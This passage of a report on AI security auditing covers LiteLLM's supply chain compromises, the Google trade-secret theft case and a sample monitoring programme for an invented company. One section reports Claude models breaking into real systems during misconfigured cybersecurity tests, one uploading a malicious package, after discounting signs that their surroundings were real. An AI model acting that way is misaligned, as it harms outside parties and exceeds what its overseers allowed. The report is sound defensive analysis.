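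| 11:39–11:40 | LiteLLM 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Malicious Docker images follow |
| 11:53–11:54 | The attacker deletes records of the release runs |
| 12:06 | A researcher at the security firm Upwind reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's staff become aware of it |
| 13:23 | PyPI freezes the package |
| 14:20 | The malicious Docker images are gone |

LiteLLM learned of the problem nearly an hour after the outside report. It was about five in the morning on the US west coast, and the company later had to wake the people who could change the Docker images. An auditor reviewing an incident response plan could test this by calling the listed numbers at night.

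### What changed between the two attacks

After March, LiteLLM promised to separate the steps of its pipeline, pin its tools, sign its releases and replace permanent publishing keys with ones that expire. PyPI confirms that LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers, which gives the pipeline a short-lived token for each release. TeamPCP had uploaded files straight to PyPI, and these changes probably explain why the October attacker did not. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that the attacker instead took over the official pipeline, which then built and signed the malware. Customers who checked the signature would therefore have found it valid.

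LiteLLM had strengthened its release process, but an experimental tool outside that process held a token that could override it. An audit limited to the pipeline would have found the improvements but missed the token. To find it, the auditor would have had to start from the most powerful account and list every place its tokens were stored.

Some advice from March also failed in October. Users of the official Docker image were safe in March, but in October the image labels "latest" and even "main-stable" pointed to the malicious build for over two and a half hours. A label can later point to a different image, so a company that wants to pin an image should use its hash. Enterprise customers who got their software from LiteLLM's private registry were unaffected.

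| Step | Check that existed | What failed | Record that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 May: key published | Staff noticed the exposed keys | Nobody revoked the master key | The published file in GitHub's history |
| 10 October: owner's token stolen | The platform required its master key | The key still worked, and the token had no limits | The attacker's internet address |
| 10 October: engineers' tokens stolen | LiteLLM had cleared out old branches | New branches could run workflows that read tokens | Times of the two deleted runs |
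| 21 October: source of the release changed | Approval rules blocked the first attempt | The owner's token could disable them | The altered pipeline settings |
| 21 October: release published | Two engineers had to take part | The attacker had both engineers' tokens | The malicious package and its signature |
| 21 October: records deleted | The pipeline recorded each run | A stolen account could delete the records | Other logs, which investigators used to rebuild the timeline |

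The deleted records delayed a correct explanation. LiteLLM first believed that the attacker had entered through an internal gateway, probably through a recently patched vulnerability, and had found the tokens in the gateway's logs. Markovic (2026), in *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*, reported this theory on 22 October. A day later, Wang attributed the breach to the unrevoked key instead and acknowledged that some earlier updates had been wrong. A company that had responded to the first account by installing the patch and checking its gateway logs would have missed the main lesson, which was to make sure keys are revoked.

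The discarded theory did reveal another risk. LiteLLM had seen cases in which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, included a user's GitHub token in a response. A gateway that logs full responses would then store a working token that anyone with access to the logs could steal.

The security firm Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the October release, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. Criminals use stolen cloud accounts to run AI models at the victim's expense. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from this release, but companies had only had five days to investigate and report one.

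### An engineer who copied Google's files

Linwei Ding's job as a software engineer at Google gave him access to confidential documents about the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains AI models. According to the US indictment, he began copying them to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and moved more than 1,000 files in about a year.

According to the indictment, he avoided immediate detection by pasting text from Google's files into the Notes program on his company laptop, saving the notes as PDF files and uploading those from Google's network. A control that matched the original files, for example by their hashes, wouldn't have matched the PDFs.

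Google noticed a later set of uploads in December 2023, while Ding was in China. He told an investigator that he had uploaded the files as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted them. He resigned later that month. Google then learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of an AI start-up. It suspended his access and searched records of his network activity, which revealed the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Google had these records for up to 19 months before using them to uncover the theft.

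While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google office in the United States, so he appeared to be at work. Google discovered this from video recordings. Door-entry records can help an auditor check other logs, but they do not show whether the person who scanned a badge was its owner.

In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. Google's detector, Facade, isn't designed to catch a theft like this, because the files were part of his normal work. How Ding copied and uploaded the files was a better clue than which files he read.

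### Test machines connected to the internet by mistake

Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by Claude models between July and September 2026, none of which began with a stolen credential. According to the instructions for the cybersecurity tests, the models were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given them internet access. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

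Anthropic also blamed the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. But the instruction to treat everything as a simulation didn't restrict their access, and a model on a properly isolated network couldn't have reached those systems however it behaved.

Anthropic discovered the break-ins by searching stored transcripts. It found the fourth only after staff noticed a gap in the first search. The transcripts were a good record but helped only after the damage was done. A simple check could have caught the mistake beforehand. A program on the test machine would try to contact an outside address, and the test wouldn't start if it got an answer. The company could also block all outgoing traffic by default and raise an alert whenever a test machine tries to send any.

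### Controls that work without anyone hearing about it

On 21 October, LiteLLM's approval rules blocked the attacker's first attempt to change the pipeline. The public knows about this only because the attacker then found another way. If the owner's token had had fewer permissions, the attack might have ended there, and LiteLLM might never have published a report.

The companies that had pinned LiteLLM in March had no breach to report, so there are no case studies of them either. Sonatype states that its tools detected and blocked the March packages within seconds. But Sonatype sells those tools, and its statement doesn't show how often they miss an attack or block a harmless package.

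Case reports can't show how often a control succeeds, or how risky it is to go without one. LiteLLM left a key active for 136 days and suffered a breach. GitGuardian's retests of leaked secrets suggest that this lapse is common. To estimate the risk from an unrevoked key, a researcher would also need to know how many of these keys were never abused.

Whether a breach becomes public also depends on who finds it. Outsiders could examine LiteLLM's malicious packages, so the company could hardly have kept the breach secret. But a provider that discovers a copied model file on its own network may tell nobody unless a law or contract requires it.

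A company can collect some of the missing evidence itself. It can count how often its approval rules block a change and find out why. It can also leave a harmless test key in a public repository and measure how long staff take to notice and revoke it.

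## How the three areas work together in one programme

The LiteLLM attackers used stolen credentials to change code, and the changed code stole more credentials. A company that checks code, data and access separately may have evidence of every step of such an attack and still miss it, because nobody looks at all the records together.

Larkfield is an invented company whose 40 employees run a service that answers architects' questions about building permits. It downloads a base model, fine-tunes it every month on public permits and on corrections from customers, and serves the result from rented machines. Its security programme has six parts:

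| Part | What Larkfield does | How often | Evidence it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared inventory | Lists model files, datasets, software, accounts and keys, with hashes and the links between them | Software updates it at every release; staff review it twice a year | Signed copies of the list, errors that each review found |
| Owners | Names one employee and a deputy for each asset | At every change of job; permissions every three months | Names, dates, permissions removed |
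| Release checks | Scans code and model files, tests the data and the model, compares hashes | Every release | Signed results, two approvals |
| Continuous records | Logs every job and request, and sends all alerts to one queue | Constantly; staff read alerts every day | Joint log for 12 months, text of prompts for 30 days |
| Independent tests | Simulates attacks and hires outsiders to try to break in | Automated tests monthly, outside testers yearly | Test plan, raw results, repairs |
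| Response plan | Sets out who revokes keys, withdraws a model and tells customers | Exercise every six months, full review yearly | Time that each step took, changes to the plan |

Some of these intervals follow published advice. The CIS Critical Security Controls, a widely used list that Google Cloud's *Assured Workloads frameworks* reproduces, call for reviewing the inventory twice a year and the response process once a year. Microsoft suggests running simulated attacks monthly or quarterly. The Government of Western Australia recommends keeping security logs for 12 months. These are conventions, and Larkfield should shorten an interval if its reviews keep finding errors.

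Log retention needs checking before the service opens. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* warns that its log store keeps records for only 30 days unless the customer changes the setting.

### Linking assets to each other and to people

Larkfield's inventory entry for the model in service includes the hashes of the base model, dataset, training script and container image, as well as the account that ran the training. Larkfield has to collect these during the run because, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, nobody can reconstruct them afterwards.

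*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes a practical way to record where model weights came from. The project, which further trained DeepSeek's V4 models, wrote a manifest at each of five stages: two kinds of training, file conversion, deployment and evaluation. One copy of each manifest stayed beside the files it described and another went to a central registry, so anyone with the weights could look up their origin even if the registry was down. Comparing the two copies can also reveal tampering if different accounts control them.

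Every asset needs a named owner, including the accounts that programs use. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) recommends a human owner with real accountability for each AI identity. If each key had had an owner, one person would have been responsible for revoking LiteLLM's exposed master key, and a deputy could have done it if the owner was on holiday.

### When an old test result is still valid

Running every check again for every release takes a lot of resources, so companies reuse old results. This is risky if the scan, the data test and the approval don't all refer to the files in the new release. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built a release gate for this problem in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026). Each test result includes the hashes of the files it covers, the policy behind it, the intended use of the service, an expiry date and the signature of an authorised tester. The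 gate blocks the release if any of these isn't valid for that release.

The researchers tested their gate against nine manipulations and faults, such as submitting a result from an earlier version, and it blocked eight. A gate that only verified signatures blocked three, and one that trusted the software choosing which tests to run blocked one. The manipulation that got past all three gates involved a file that affected the test but was missing from the test's list of dependencies.

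Such omissions are common. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 changes in 714 public machine learning pipelines. Reusing results avoided 83.4% of the work, but 31% of the pipelines reused at least one result after an unlisted input had changed. Automatically adding all imported code to the lists cut the share of changes with this problem from 3.3% to 0.4%, and reuse still avoided 81.6% of the work. Public projects may be less careful than commercial ones, but the remedy adds so little work that Larkfield could adopt it anyway.

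Larkfield could also rerun a random tenth of the reused tests for each release. A missing dependency that affects n releases goes undetected with probability (1 − 0.1)^n, which is still 12% after 20 releases. Random reruns are therefore more useful as a supplement to complete dependency lists than as a replacement.

### Who ran which code on which data?

Larkfield's joint log ties each action to a person or entity, a piece of code and a version of the data. One record might look like this:

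| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 18 November 2026, 02:14 UTC |
| Run number | 88213 |
| Identity | Service account "trainer", acting for Maya Okafor |
| Approval | Change 412 |
| Action | Read 1.2 GB |
| Code | Container image with hash 7c1e… |
| Data | Public permits, version 37, hash b2d0… |
| Previous record | Hash e61b… |

Suppose that two days later a security firm reports that a text-cleaning package steals data, and Larkfield finds the package in image 7c1e…. With three separate logs, investigators could establish the following:

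- The sign-in log shows that "trainer" was active that night.
- The deployment log shows that two images were running under that account, one of them with the malicious package.
- The data log shows that the account read both the public permits and the customers' corrections.

Investigators can search the joint log for the hash of the image containing the package and see that the image read only the public permits. Without that log, they couldn't tell which image had read which dataset, so they would have to assume that the package had stolen customer data.

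Separate logs would work as well as one large database if every entry included the run number and the code's hash, so that entries could be linked across logs. The software that starts the jobs should supply the number and the hash, because a malicious program could supply false ones.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a prototype that records dataset, training, evaluation, approval and serving events in one chronological log, with fields for checking that nobody has altered it. Most commercial platforms leave some of this work to the customer. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) examined 27 platforms for running agents and models. None used a hash by default to identify the full configuration (model, instructions, tools and skills), and only two offered this as an option.

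Sixteen of the platforms assigned version numbers by default. A version number is easier to read than a hash, but it doesn't let an auditor verify the contents. On Vercel, a routing rule can change which model handles a request while the deployment keeps the same identity. Larkfield should therefore hash the routing rules along with the model and system prompt, and log that hash with every request.

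### Combining three weak signals

A joint log also makes it possible to combine warnings that mean little separately. Suppose one of Larkfield's automated jobs uses a new software package, reads an unusual amount of data and contacts a new internet address. The likelihood ratio of each signal is the share of attacks that show it divided by the share of harmless jobs that show it. With invented shares:

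| Signal | Attacks | Harmless jobs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New dependency | 50% | 1% | 50 |
| Unusual data read | 40% | 2% | 20 |
| New outbound address | 60% | 2% | 30 |

Attacks are rare, so assume prior odds of 1 to 100,000 that a given job is malicious. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by each ratio:

posterior odds = (1 / 100,000) × 50 × 20 × 30 = 0.3

probability = 0.3 / (1 + 0.3) ≈ 23%

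The new dependency, the strongest signal, gives odds of only 50 to 100,000 on its own, or about 0.05%, that the job is harmful. If Larkfield runs 500 jobs a day, about five harmless ones have a new dependency, ten read an unusual amount and ten contact a new address. Three teams that each monitored one signal would soon learn to ignore their alerts. All three signals would occur together in a harmless job only about once in 500 days, so an analyst who sees them together should investigate immediately.

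The multiplication assumes that the signals are independent, both among attacks and among harmless jobs. In practice, a legitimate update can cause all three. A new version of an import package might download a file from a new address and then read the whole dataset again. Suppose half of the harmless jobs with a new dependency also contact a new address, and a fifth of those read an unusual amount of data. The three signals then coincide in

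1% × 50% × 20% = 0.1%

of harmless jobs, which is 250 times as often as before. They still coincide in 12% of attacks, so the combined ratio is 120 instead of 30,000. The probability of an attack falls from 23% to 0.12%, and Larkfield gets a false alert every other day.

Signals may cluster in attacks too, but that can't rescue the 23%. Only 40% of attacks involve an unusual read, so at most 40% can show all three signals, and the probability can't exceed about 0.4%. The correct calculation uses the ratio for each new signal among jobs that already show the earlier ones:

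posterior odds = prior odds × LR(A) × LR(B given A) × LR(C given A and B)

Larkfield can estimate the probability of the signals in harmless jobs, which is one half of each ratio, by counting how often they have coincided in past jobs. It would need to do similar counting before using scores from its UEBA software as likelihood ratios. An analyst can also check the inventory to see whether the new package's hash belongs to an approved update. Approval doesn't prove that the package is safe, because an update can itself be malicious, as it was with LiteLLM's scanner. The analyst should also find out who controls the new address.

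### Does joint monitoring catch more attacks?

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of joint and separate monitoring on a working AI service. The closest study is *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, which simulated a 200-person company based on public descriptions of Google's infrastructure. The simulation's 35 log sources cover sign-ins, code reviews, builds, data reads and running programs.

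The main comparison used the same attacks and detectors with and without links between people, devices, programs and data. With the links, a warning about any one of these items also raised the risk scores of the items linked to it. Each version was limited to ten false alerts a day.

| Attacks | Found with links | Found without links |
|---|---|---|
| 121 that crossed two or more layers of the infrastructure | 81% | 62% |
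| 238 within one layer | 66% | 63% |

Linking therefore helped mainly with the attacks it was designed for. The method of combining warnings also made a great difference. In a related test without links, simply adding up the scores found 2% of attacks within the same budget. Treating each warning as an independent piece of evidence raised this to 10%, using the formula

new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − weight)

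The detection rate reached 49% when the system gave less weight to rules that fire often. For example, a rule that fires 90 times a day counted for a tenth of its original score.

These results are probably better than a real company would get. Every simulated system kept logs and the identifiers always matched, which favours joint monitoring, according to the paper. Without the list of who owns which device, one version produced 64% more false alerts. The linked system found 97% of attacks of the types known when its rules were tuned, but only 30% of attacks of types added later. On real sign-in logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the detectors found testers posing as attackers only once within 100 false alerts a day. Those logs came from a single source, so there was little to link.

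Adding more logs doesn't always help much. Wang and Stadler (2025), in *A Modular Framework for Rapidly Building Intrusion Predictors*, trained software to recognise the stages of an attack from security alerts in a public dataset. With alerts from one tool, the software's F1 score was 0.305. Adding a tool that collected different information raised the score to 0.530, but adding one whose logs the first tool already processed raised it only to 0.322. All the recordings in the dataset contain the same sequence of attack stages, so the software might do worse on a new attack. The comparison still supports choosing logs that cover different things.

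### How Microsoft and Google join the areas

Microsoft's cloud security benchmark v2, a preview version, has seven controls for AI. The first brings together checks on code, data and access when a company approves a model. The company checks the model's hash, scans the model, tests it with simulated attacks, validates the origin of the training data, and gets approval from the security team and a business owner. Different people develop, review and deploy the model. A later control sends user names, times, prompts, answers and data access to a central log. Microsoft doesn't include the code's hash or the dataset version among the items to log, so Larkfield would have to add them.

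Google combines the three areas in an automated audit. *Audit smarter* (Khurana and Bhangale, 2025) introduced Google Cloud's Recommended AI Controls, a framework now called Google Recommended AI Essentials, which runs in the tool Audit Manager. The customer chooses which projects to examine, and the tool collects evidence from the services those projects use, reports violations and can repeat the audit on a schedule.

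| | Microsoft | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Where the areas meet | Model approval and a central log | One automated audit of many services |
| Code | Hashes, scans, simulated attacks | Automatic upgrades, protection of the start-up process |
| Data | Origin, labels for sensitive data | Mostly encryption keys that the customer controls |
| Access | Separate roles, narrow permissions for agents | No root access on workbench machines, limits on default accounts |
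| Main evidence | Approvals, test results, logs | Pass or fail for each setting |

Google Cloud lists 28 controls in the current framework, and 12 of them require customers to manage their own encryption keys. Software can test such settings quickly and consistently. But none of the controls covers where a dataset came from or whether anyone approved a particular model, and encrypting a poisoned record does not make it safe to use. Microsoft's list covers these questions, but a company needs skilled people to answer them.

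Google's production systems link code and data access more closely. According to Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, Google reviews and approves production software before deployment, particularly if the software can reach sensitive data. Larkfield could apply the same idea by allowing only programs whose hashes are on its approved list to access customers' corrections.

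### Objections to joining the areas

A central log is an attractive target for attackers. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that providers' logs can contain prompts and responses, and that an administrator's key for reading audit logs is a sensitive credential. Attackers can also get in through security tools, as the compromise of LiteLLM's scanner showed. Larkfield can reduce the damage from a breach by keeping hashes and run numbers in the joint log and storing the text of prompts elsewhere. Jobs should be able to add records but not read or delete them, and scanners should run without access to publishing keys.

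*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends protecting agents' logs and making tampering evident. An outside party could record the root of the log's hash tree each day, so that nobody at Larkfield could rewrite old entries undetected. A thief who obtained the combined log could still learn which accounts handle valuable data. That risk seems worth taking, because separate logs also need administrators and keys, and a small company may protect three stores less carefully than one.

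More links can also mean more alerts. At its usual setting, the linked system in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* raised 19 false alerts a day, compared with 11 for the version without links. Analysts opened about twice as many case files for each attack found. In another test, one of the better detectors found 62% of attacks while raising no more than ten false alerts a day, but only 32% after the company grew tenfold.

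The best response is to limit alerts to the number staff can investigate and choose the system that finds the most attacks within that limit. The linked system still did best by this measure. Larkfield should also merge alerts about the same run into one case and drop logs that don't improve detection. In the simulation, removing performance measurements and call traces, which made up 14% of all events, made no measurable difference to detection, but removing the logs of running programs cut the detection rate from 72% to 28%.

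If Larkfield handles 100,000 requests a day and each record takes 500 bytes, a year of the joint log fills about 18 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. Staff time costs much more, so a company with 40 employees has to decide what to leave out. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion* advises on which logs to send first to a SIEM, a system that collects and analyses security records. The Government of Western Australia suggests collecting more from critical systems and moving bulky logs to cheaper storage.

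Small firms can also share the work. *AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) describes health start-ups that store users' data on a common platform, which manages consent and records how analysts use the data. The start-ups avoid building their own systems, but a fault in the platform could affect all of them. A firm that can't afford Larkfield's whole programme might start with an inventory of its models, datasets and keys, run numbers in every log, and two approvals for each release. It should also check what its cloud provider records. Google's Vertex AI, for example, logs data access only if the customer turns this on, according to *Beyond Training*.

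A programme with so many checks can encourage people to complete the list and stop thinking. Microsoft warns that passing its automated policy tests gives "only a partial view" of compliance. A list can overlook problems such as the missing dependency that passed every gate in Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's tests, because no check can cover a file that nobody thought to declare.

Dropping the lists would be worse, since people forget routine steps. Software can run the checks that have a clear right answer, leaving the auditor time for open questions. Larkfield's auditor might pick one wrong answer that a customer received last month and try to trace it to the model, system prompt, data and people behind it. The outside testers should choose their own way in, without seeing the company's list of controls first.
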